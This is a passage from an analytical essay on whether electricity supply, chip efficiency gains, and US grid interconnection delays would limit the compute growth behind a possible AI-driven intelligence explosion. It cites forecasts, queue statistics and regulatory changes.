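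Anthropic expects faster growth. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) forecasts that the United States will need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. The company based this on outside forecasts of up to 117 GW worldwide that year and on the US share of global data center power use, which is almost half. It also expected a single training run to need 5 GW in 2028. With a handful of companies at the frontier, training would take 20–25 GW, and serving customers would take at least as much. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits, so it had a reason to favor high numbers. Still, if half of today's capacity is in the United States, 50 GW by 2028 is roughly on trend. The 5 GW training run fits current plans less well, because it would need more than twice the IT power of the largest site on Epoch AI's list. A developer would have to spread it over several sites, as Google has done with smaller runs.

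*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), models three scenarios in which generative AI continues to grow rapidly for two years (as in the dot-com boom), five years (as with the personal computer), or eight or more (as in the Second Industrial Revolution). In the longest scenario, generative AI's power demand in the United States grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. To estimate demand, CSIS divided projected investment by the falling price of chips and assumed that the power needed per H100-equivalent drops from 1,400 watts to 249. It concluded that finance and chip production could probably keep up, and that electricity was the most serious challenge.

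The two-year scenario, in which the surge that began in late 2023 was about to end, has already proved wrong. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects their investment to rise by 75% in 2026.

The IEA's forecast is the most cautious of the four. The IEA expects consumption by all data centers to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and consumption by AI-focused data centers to triple. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA forecasts this slowdown partly because it thinks shortages of grid connections, equipment and chips make faster growth less likely in the near term.

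### Whether such forecasts overshoot

The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, argues that the industry has made this mistake before. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Data centers actually used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. (That excludes computers in homes and offices, but the claim was still wildly wrong.)

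Lovins sees several reasons to expect a repeat. AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year, so each unit of service needs much less electricity. Forecasters also extrapolate from a few places where data centers are unusually concentrated, such as northern Virginia, and from power requests for projects that may never be built. In Texas, requests from large new users of all kinds rose from 41 to 99 GW in a year, more than the state's record peak load of 85.5 GW. Lovins expects that many of the proposed data centers will never be built, and he warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in wasted investment.

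Electricity demand since then suggests he was wrong about AI itself. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's earlier projection, while total electricity use rose 3%. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people used AI more, and for tasks such as video generation and agentic work that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

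Forecasts have been both too low and too high. Anthropic cites a 2023 forecast that AI data centers would need 14–19 GW worldwide by 2028, but Epoch AI's count passed that range three years early. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* quotes an estimate that all data centers could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. Consumption would have had to more than double in a single year to reach that level, although the estimate may include cryptocurrency. Individual projects also run late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach 1 GW of facility power by May 2026. Six months after that date, it had 676 MW of IT power, which is less than 1 GW of facility power even with generous overheads.

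Lovins's warning about speculative requests still stands, since most of the evidence against him concerns sites that companies did build. But if consumption is low because developers stop wanting more power, premise 2 fails. If it is low because they can't get the power they want, premise 2 is true and the low figure is evidence for premise 3. The IEA's forecast already includes some limits on supply, so it is a poor guide to how much power AI companies would use without them. EPRI's training forecast has the opposite limitation, because it does not explicitly account for limits on supply.

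## How much more computation each watt yields

Newer chips do more computation with each watt, so AI's power use grows more slowly than its compute. The relation is exact:

growth factor of power = growth factor of compute ÷ growth factor of computation per watt

The record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, and the record for power doubles every ten. According to Epoch AI, the compute record rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Compute is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so computation per watt should have grown by about 43% a year (3.3/2.3 ≈ 1.43). Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives almost the same rate for the chips themselves, whose efficiency doubles every two years.

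The close match is partly luck. If each doubling time were off by half a month, the result could be anywhere from 1.26 to 1.63. The two measurements also aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI works out the power of some sites from their chips.

A longer record gives a slightly lower figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems. Between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and their power needs doubled every 13 months, a factor of 1.9 a year. The formula gives a gain of 32% a year in computation per watt, and the paper's own regression gives 34%. Almost all of the gain came from better chips.

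At the rates for single sites, compute grows about 35-fold in three years, computation per watt 3-fold and power 12-fold. Premise 2 therefore holds if the acceleration needs compute to grow anywhere near as fast as it does now, but fails if growth of 40% a year or less is enough.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on chips adds about as many watts of demand as it used to. The power that chips need therefore grows as long as spending on them does.

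### Where the gain comes from

A chip uses most of its energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and packing them closer shortens the wires. Lower voltage helps even more. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a 10% cut in voltage saves 19% of that energy.

Lower precision means storing each number with fewer binary digits (bits). As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains are gone. This matters for forecasts because some popular estimates of chip progress compare an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that mixing precisions this way nearly doubles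 the apparent rate of progress.

Specialized circuits save energy by doing one kind of work in bulk. AI computation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores to its data center chips in 2017. The first version performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions at each step, compared with one of each for an ordinary core.

Recent gains in computation per watt were large and will be hard to repeat. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 joules on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 joules on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years and threefold in the next four. The latter is about 31% a year, so 40% a year may be somewhat optimistic for the near future.

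Moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical figures of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for fetching a single bit from external memory. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's chips.) Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. So designers place memory right beside the processor and arrange the work so that the chip uses each number many times before fetching another.

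Better cooling can add less. Epoch AI estimates a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Eliminating all cooling and power-conversion losses could therefore let a site run only 20% to 40% more equipment, and this gain would come only once. The industry's biggest past saving came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into modern cloud facilities. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI laboratories can't repeat that saving because they started out in modern facilities.

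### Peak and delivered efficiency

These trends mostly describe peak efficiency, which is a chip's maximum speed divided by its rated power. A chip delivers less when it waits for data, other chips or repairs.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak computation per watt of Google's TPU chips rose about 29-fold from 2017 to 2025. That figure compares 16-bit operations on the oldest chip with 8-bit operations on the newest, Ironwood. With 16-bit operations on both, the gain is about 15-fold, or 40% a year, the same rate as Epoch AI's trend.

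Most of that gain came in jumps. Peak efficiency rose only 6% from the 2021 generation to the 2023 generation, then nearly sixfold to Ironwood. Jouppi and colleagues also compare each chip's operating emissions per operation actually performed, which depend on measured rather than peak efficiency. On that measure, Ironwood was about 3.7 times as good as its predecessor, which is still a very large improvement for two years but about a third less than the peak figures suggest.

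Slow memory is one reason for such gaps. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubles every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, over five years, speed rises about elevenfold and bandwidth less than threefold. Work that needs a lot of data for each operation therefore gains much less from a new chip than the chip's peak speed suggests.

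But delivered performance can also rise faster than peak performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. If power per unit of raw compute fell at its usual rate, the world's AI chips could do about 2.5 times as much agent work per watt as a year earlier. This figure covers only one year, but it concerns the kind of work that automated researchers do.

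### A frozen power supply

If AI data centers could get no more power from tomorrow, their compute would still grow, because owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a site that always had the newest chips would double its compute about every two years, or every 2.6 years at the slower rate of 31%.

No company replaces all its chips every year. The table shows how much a site's compute would grow with fixed power if the site started with new chips, the best available chips improved by 40% a year and the owner replaced the oldest chips first.

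| Share of power moved to new chips each year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 times | 3.8 times | 7.5 times |
| Half | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 6.5 times |
| A quarter | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 4.9 times |
| A sixth | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |

If a site replaces only a sixth of its chips each year, its compute takes four years to double for the first time. Once it has replaced every chip, its compute also doubles every two years, but stays well below that of a site that replaces chips faster.

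Jouppi and colleagues assume a six-year lifetime for TPUs, but chips usually stop being used for the most demanding work sooner. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip's release. Today a company can keep its old chips running beside the new ones. If power were capped, the old chips would use power that the new ones needed. A B200 can do three times as much work as an A100 with the same power, so the owner would have a strong reason to retire the A100 early.

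Most sites would also start with some older chips, so they could gain immediately by replacing them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents in total, drawing more than 10 GW before server and building overheads. That is roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, only slightly less than the H100's own 700 watts. A B200 needs about 430 watts for the same computation, so replacing the whole stock with B200s would have raised the world's AI compute by about half without any new power. The stock has improved since that count, so the remaining gain is probably smaller.

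Companies already buy enough chips to replace the existing stock quickly. According to Pilz and colleagues, the Colossus system had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025 and needed 300 MW, or roughly $23 billion per gigawatt. If the world has about 50 GW of AI capacity, replacing a quarter of it each year would cost around $290 billion at that price. Five technology companies together invested more than $400 billion in 2025, although not all of that went on chips.

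New chips, which now add to total AI capacity, could replace old ones instead. If capacity grows by about 20 GW this year, chip production at that rate could replace a 50 GW stock in two and a half years. Production might not continue at that rate, though, because it depends on one company in Taiwan for most manufacturing and on three companies for most of the memory. Some older buildings would also need new cooling systems before they could take the latest chips.

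If chips were plentiful but power was scarce, owners could also run more chips at a lower voltage. Each chip would be slower but use less energy per operation, so the site would compute more with the same power.

Effective compute could therefore still grow considerably if the power supply were frozen. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and computation per watt rising 40%, it would grow by a factor of about 4.2 a year, compared with around 10 today. This assumes that older hardware is replaced quickly and that algorithms can keep improving at the same pace when compute for experiments grows more slowly.

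### The rebound effect

A common objection is that efficiency doesn't save energy, because people use more of anything that gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the extreme case, the Jevons paradox, use grows so much that total energy consumption rises.

AI's recent history appears to fit the extreme case. Ostrovsky notes that training and running a model of a given capability take less and less energy, but developers build much larger models, which attract more customers. Total power use has risen. It is hard to tell how much of that rise came from efficiency, since demand for AI would probably have grown quickly anyway.

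The objection is a good reason to doubt that efficiency will prevent a power shortage, but it doesn't apply once the shortage arrives. If a site can draw at most one gigawatt and its computation per watt doubles, its compute doubles. Even if demand triples at the same time, the site still draws one gigawatt, and some of the demand goes unmet.

Rebound could still affect research indirectly if customers and researchers compete for the same capped supply. Cheaper computation might attract so many customers that a company gave them all the extra capacity. The company could instead give that capacity to researchers if research became more valuable than sales.

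### How far efficiency can still rise

Computation per watt has grown since the first electronic computers, but more slowly in this century. Koomey's law is the observation that it doubled about every 1.5 years. Ho and colleagues cite that rate for 1946 to 2000 and a doubling time of 2.7 years since then. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best scientific supercomputers went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. That is about a 15-fold gain, whereas Koomey's original rate would have produced an 80- to 100-fold gain.

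Physics sets a minimum for the energy of ordinary computation. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. But an operation involves many bits, and a practical chip needs far more than the minimum energy to store each one reliably, so nobody should expect to gain a factor of 250 million.

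Ho and colleagues tried to estimate a realistic limit for conventional chips. They add up two costs for each 4-bit operation:

- Switching transistors. They assume 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each.
- Charging wires. They multiply the number of wires by their average length, their capacitance per meter (how much charge they hold at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. The lowest voltage they allow is 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

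With middle values, each cost is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They divided by 16 to convert this to 16-bit operations, because a multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about 16 times as many parts. The result is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

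The estimate of the remaining gain over the H100 has a standard deviation of about a factor of five, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, a 40-fold gain would take 11 years, a 207-fold gain 16 and a 1,000-fold gain about 20. The wires are a particular worry because their capacitance per centimeter barely changed between 2007 and 2022, while in Ho and colleagues' most optimistic case it falls tenfold.

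Even under the central estimate, computation could grow a lot without any more power. The one-gigawatt site with 700,000 H100s could eventually do the work of 145 million H100s, several times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If AI made chips improve much faster, 16 years of progress could take only a few, and the physical limit would matter sooner.

The estimate covers only digital chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits would recover some of that energy, and Landauer's minimum would not apply to them in the same way. The estimate also excludes analog chips and chips that compute inside the memory. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for developing accelerators beyond conventional digital technology. The paper describes a research direction, so these devices are unlikely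 to relieve a power shortage in the next few years.

### Whether AI could design better chips sooner

AI systems that do AI research could presumably also design chips that need less power. There seems to be room for such improvement even without smaller transistors. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier needs. Many of the extra transistors control the work and keep it reliable, but a better design might need fewer of them.

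Jouppi and colleagues put the time to design, fabricate and deploy an AI chip at two to three years. If the total is 30 months and design takes half, an AI that designed a perfect chip overnight would still wait 15 months for it to reach data centers in quantity. Eliminating the design time would also shorten the schedule only once. For efficiency to keep growing faster than 40% a year, each generation would have to bring a larger gain, or new generations would have to come more often.

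Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Smaller transistors require new factory processes, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. AI might help engineers get more working chips out of existing factories, but new machines and factories, like power plants, take years to build.

Very specialized chips carry another risk, because AI methods may change before the chips arrive. Google's first TPUs avoided this problem, though skeptics had raised it as an objection. The basic design from 2017 still works well, even though Google's main type of AI model has changed completely. But an intelligence explosion could change methods much faster, and a chip built for one kind of model might be out of date on delivery.

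Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has only recently started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips. Most of the chips that will enter service in the next two years are therefore probably already in production or in design. An intelligence explosion that took months would have to run almost entirely on these chips and the ones already installed. If it took five years, AI-designed chips could make up a large share of installed chips by the end.

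## Why power plants, power lines and grid connections take years

Premise 3 is that no source can supply the extra power fast enough. In its strongest form, it relies on power plants taking longer to come online than data centers. Several developers have built data centers that draw a gigawatt in two years or less. A large power plant in the United States typically starts operating about five years after its developer asks to connect it to the grid. If an intelligence explosion took two years, a plant whose developer applied on the first day would start operating about three years after the explosion ended. Any grid power that AI companies used in the meantime would have to come from plants and lines that already existed or were far along in development.

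This argument holds even if the country has plenty of fuel and sunlight, as long as every new plant, line and large customer has to go through the same slow approvals and compete for the same equipment and electricians. It applies to the public grid, not to developers who generate power on site. It is also mostly about the United States, which has about half of the world's AI capacity. China adds power much faster than the United States does.

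### From application to operation

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the process for a power plant, which is similar on every major US grid:

1. The developer applies, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land.
2. In a system impact study, the grid operator adds the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. If the new power would overload a line or transformer, the operator estimates the cost of an upgrade.
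3. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. In a further study, the operator works out how to connect the plant physically and quotes a price for that too. The developer can withdraw again.
5. The two sides sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the terms and says who pays for what.
6. The utility builds the upgrades, and the developer builds the plant.

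Withdrawals cause much of the delay because each study assumes that earlier projects will go ahead. Suppose a line is full, and plant A agrees to pay for a second line that also has room for plant B. The operator tells B that it needs no upgrade. If A then withdraws, the operator has to remove the second line from its model and study B again, and it may charge B the full cost of the line. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running.

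A larger bill can make the next developer withdraw too, which leads to more restudies. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025) analyzes the queues of 56 US grid operators and utilities for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of the 2024 withdrawals whose stage was known, more than a third came in the last two stages, when withdrawals disrupt other projects most. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reports that developers who finished their projects in 2019–2023 paid 44% more to connect than those who finished in the previous five years.

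### How long plants wait

The median time from request to operation was under 20 months for plants that opened in 2005, 36 months in 2015, and 55 months in both 2023 and 2024. The laboratory's newest edition, which the American Public Power Association summarizes, puts it at more than five years for 2025. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the laboratory's data, shows one early sign of improvement, a median of 4.8 years for the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

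The 55-month figure is probably too low for a large plant outside Texas. More than half of the plants in the 2024 sample were in Texas, where connections are faster. Larger plants also take longer. Among plants that opened between 2010 and 2024, the median was 18 months for those under 5 megawatts and 56 months for those of 200 megawatts or more.

Grid operators are responsible for only part of the wait, which also includes the time developers spend finding customers, getting permits and building the plant. For plants that opened in 2024, the median time from connection agreement to operation was 35 months, compared with 11 months for plants that opened in 2007. Solar projects in California have recently taken more than four years after signing, largely for reasons outside the connection process. Even if grid operators could finish their studies instantly, a wait of about three years would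 therefore remain.

By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they filed between 2000 and 2019, and only 19% had led to an operating plant. Measured by capacity, the operating share was 13% overall and 17% for gas plants. Developers withdraw more than 40% of projects even after signing a connection agreement.

### Two queues full of phantom projects

Power plants and large users, such as data centers and factories, wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. The grid operator or utility does similar studies for both, but for large users it checks whether the grid can deliver power to the site. A data center that relies on a new power plant elsewhere on the grid has to wait until both are connected.

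Many of the power plants in the queue will never be built. A place in the queue has been cheap and valuable, so developers apply before they have customers, or apply at several locations for one project and keep the best offer. As the wait grows, they have more reason to apply early, which makes the wait longer. At the end of 2024, the queue held 2,290 GW of generation and storage, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants.

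The queue for large users is even less reliable. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* notes that, unlike power plants, large users have no standard disclosure rules. Industry experts suspect that AI companies file requests for many sites at once and wait to see which gets power first.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies 90% of the state's electricity. In October 2025, data centers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of demand to it. The record demand from all of ERCOT's customers together was then 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). By August 2026, large users were asking for about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers. That is more than eight times the world's current AI capacity, but Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to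 the Test* stresses that it isn't a forecast of what companies will build.

Phantom projects, which are unlikely to be built, still delay real ones because engineers have to study them and planners can't tell which lines the grid will need. A long queue is therefore good evidence that grid connections are slow, but its length is a very poor guide to how much power AI companies will lack.

### Lines, equipment and workers

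After a grid operator approves a connection, it still has to be built. Works in Progress cites a survey in which power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delays. A long high-voltage line crosses the land of many owners and often several counties or states, and a permit dispute in any of them can delay the whole line. In a July 2026 draft study of the country's transmission needs, the US Department of Energy (DOE) described a "pressing need" for more transmission, partly because of data centers. The department was still accepting comments on the draft in September (DOE, 2026).

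A gigawatt site also needs large transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that disconnect faulty circuits. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a finished building can't open without them. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of equipment and skilled labor threaten even prominent projects backed by big technology companies. Power plants, transmission lines and data centers need many of the same parts and electricians, so a rush to build one can slow the others.

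Part of this problem may be temporary. US electricity use hardly grew between 2005 and 2023, so utilities had little reason to build. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says the industry "got out of practice". Manufacturers and utilities can regain that practice, but they first have to train workers and expand factories.

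### Shortfalls in PJM and Texas

PJM, the largest US grid, serves an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. It uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks in a future year. The auction for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress reports that in 2025 PJM couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand.

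High prices normally attract new plants, but a new plant in PJM has to get through the slowest connection queue in the country. Many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited there for five years or more. According to an estimate in Works in Progress, the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of those projects. PJM also stopped reviewing new connection requests in 2022 and planned to resume in 2026.

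ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. That forecast depends on how many of the requested data centers ERCOT expects companies to build, so it is a weaker sign of scarcity than it sounds. National forecasts have been unstable too. In 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more growth than it had projected a year earlier.

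A shortfall in an auction or forecast doesn't necessarily lead to blackouts. Gramlich says utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably. For AI companies, a shortage would therefore mainly mean waiting longer for a connection, or being offered one that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that summer, 61% of US adults opposed new data centers in their area.

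Electricity bills are one reason power plants, power lines and grid connections take years. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that in 2025 data centers raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Across four grids, data centers paid only $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth.

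The votes probably overstate how often developers will be refused, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. A developer can also move to a county with less opposition, though it may have to find new land, apply for new permits and rejoin the grid connection queue.

Opposition can also spread to an entire state. On August 3, 2026, after a public backlash, Texas governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of new data center connections until ERCOT had audited the proposals. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The research firm BNEF warned that it could cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

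But ERCOT had already planned to check these projects, so the order mainly made the checks happen sooner and added some requirements. ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). State environmental regulators, who issue separate permits, had resumed their reviews by mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). A four-month pause hardly matters if an intelligence explosion takes five years, but it matters more if the explosion takes only one, because the pause would then last a third of that time.

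### How fast data centers go up

Epoch AI's building times range from 1 to 3.6 years, and several are two years or less. Each starts when satellite images or permits show that a company has begun to clear land or build, and ends on the earliest date when the whole site has at least a gigawatt of facility power. Some of these end dates are in the future and come from company plans.

Comparing two years for a data center with five for a power plant is somewhat unfair, because the five years include the plant's application and studies, whereas a data center's developer may have applied for power long before clearing any land. Epoch AI also tracks only sites where construction has begun, so its figures leave out projects that never secured power. Comparing only construction times is fairer. Power plants that opened in 2024 took a median of 35 months from agreement to operation, and gigawatt data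 centers take between 12 and 43 months. Plants are still slower than the fastest data centers, but the gap is much smaller.

The data centers that are built fastest can still be ready well before they have power. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but supplying it can take a lot longer.

### The evidence on delays and cancellations

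Mills (2026) reports in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* that Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that it expects energy bottlenecks to stall the AI race. "Power is probably the forever bottleneck," wrote Jason Tofsky, who heads the bank's digital infrastructure investment banking.

Goldman's own forecast is less dramatic than this language. Goldman expects data centers' power demand worldwide to rise 170% between 2025 and 2030, or about 22% a year. Demand would keep growing, but far more slowly than AI capacity, which has recently nearly doubled each year. Mills's article also puts the US queue for power plants and storage at about 2,600 GW. The queue peaked at that level at the end of 2023 and had fallen to 1,919 GW by June 2026.

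Goldman also counts 86 projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and links 76 of them directly to local opposition. This suggests that local opposition has stopped or delayed far more projects than equipment shortages have. But the count combines cancellations with delays and treats a small site the same as a gigawatt campus, so it doesn't measure how many gigawatts were lost or delayed. Opposition is also easier to count than failed connection requests, because residents hold public meetings, while a developer who can't get power may drop a site before announcing it.

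Two other forecasts give the same range, 50–60%, for different things. Burke predicts that 50–60% of data center projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedules that companies hope for. Martucci reports that Goldman expects only 50–60% of planned data center capacity to come online as planned. Both are predictions, so neither is evidence of how many projects have failed so far.

### Enough electricity but too little delivery

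Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but lacks a way to deliver it. Grids need enough capacity to meet the year's highest demand, which lasts only a few hours. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. Elsewhere, full transmission lines block power from cheap plants, so operators have to run expensive local ones instead. Such inefficiencies added $11.5 billion to US power costs in 2023.

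One popular statistic makes the shortage of supply look worse than it is because it compares only growth rates. The insurance broker Howden calculates that since 2000, power to data centers has grown 19% a year and US grid capacity only 2%. Data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth takes up about another 1% of the grid's capacity each year, roughly half of what the grid adds. At these rates, data centers would need all of the new capacity in about five years, once their share passed a tenth. This could happen sooner, since AI's power use is growing much faster than 19% a year.

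This reply doesn't refute premise 3, because a data center is as useless without a connection as it is without a power plant. But it suggests a faster remedy, since a regulator can change a connection rule in months, while a new power plant takes years to build.

How long a power plant waits to connect depends heavily on the grid's rules. In Texas, ERCOT lets a new plant connect before anyone builds the wider grid upgrades, and orders it to cut its output when lines are full. Rand and colleagues found that requests in Texas took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar type of connection elsewhere. Other organized US grids offer such connections too, but 87% of the capacity in their queues has requested firm service instead, because plants without it lose the payments for being available at peak demand. Data centers could accept similar flexible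 terms to use the grid's spare capacity.

### What regulators have changed

The largest reform is Order 2023, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adopted in 2023 and which took effect in most regions in 2024. Grid operators now study projects in clusters and split the cost of an upgrade among the projects that need it, so one withdrawal disrupts the others less. They also give priority to projects that are ready, charge higher deposits, and require developers to control 90% of the land for a project when they apply. In 2025, FERC also approved a limit on the size of the queue at MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, and a one-time fast track at PJM for plants that would make the grid more reliable.

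The US queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid has shrunk by about a quarter since the end of 2023. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, attributes much of the decline to reforms in California, PJM and New York. But a shorter queue doesn't by itself add power, and this one shrank mainly because developers withdrew requests, including more than 750 GW in 2025 alone.

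Signed agreements are better evidence of progress. Four large grids each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, including more than 30 GW each in California and Texas. S&P Global (2026) finds that more than 22% of projects in the queue now have an approved agreement. The industry group Advanced Energy United (2026) is more reserved, rating the grid operators from "promising" to "incomplete".

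Reform of the queue for large users has only just begun. In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a process called Batch Zero, which studies sites of at least 75 megawatts together instead of one at a time. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says it is the first in the US to do this for large users. ERCOT (2026) reports that about 205 gigawatts of requests qualified for the first batch, while 315 projects had no qualifying study. The timetable runs to April 2027. The qualifying requests total more than twice the grid's record demand, so many will probably get less power than they asked for, or get it later.

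Other changes are further off. A Texas law requires large users to disclose duplicate requests, but regulators have until December 2026 to write the rules. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that the governor's energy office in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, asked in July for cluster studies of large users. A Senate bill would require the other organized grids to offer power plants a basic connection like the one in Texas. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country.

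### What the plants already on the way could supply

Construction takes about three years after an agreement, so most new grid power before 2029 will come from projects that already have an agreement. At the end of 2025, 536 GW of capacity in the queue had a draft or signed agreement. About 165 GW of that was storage, which does not generate electricity. The rest included roughly 247 GW of solar, 73 GW of wind and 46 GW of gas.

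Suppose developers withdraw 40% of these projects and finish the others within three years. If solar plants average a quarter of their maximum output, wind farms a third and gas plants all of it, the new plants would supply about 80 GW on average. Gramlich estimates that data centers account for about half of the growth in demand, so their share would be about 40 GW. AI data centers usually draw 70% of their capacity, so that share would support nearly 60 GW of new AI capacity if all of it went to AI.

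The United States probably has about 25 GW of AI capacity now. Adding 60 GW in three years would mean growth of about 50% a year, down from the recent 90%. If computation per watt kept rising 40% a year, US AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year instead of 2.7. This estimate is partly optimistic because it ignores plant closures, demand from other kinds of data centers and the need to store solar power for the night. It also leaves out on-site generation and spare capacity on the existing grid, which could raise the total.

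## Generating power on site to avoid the wait

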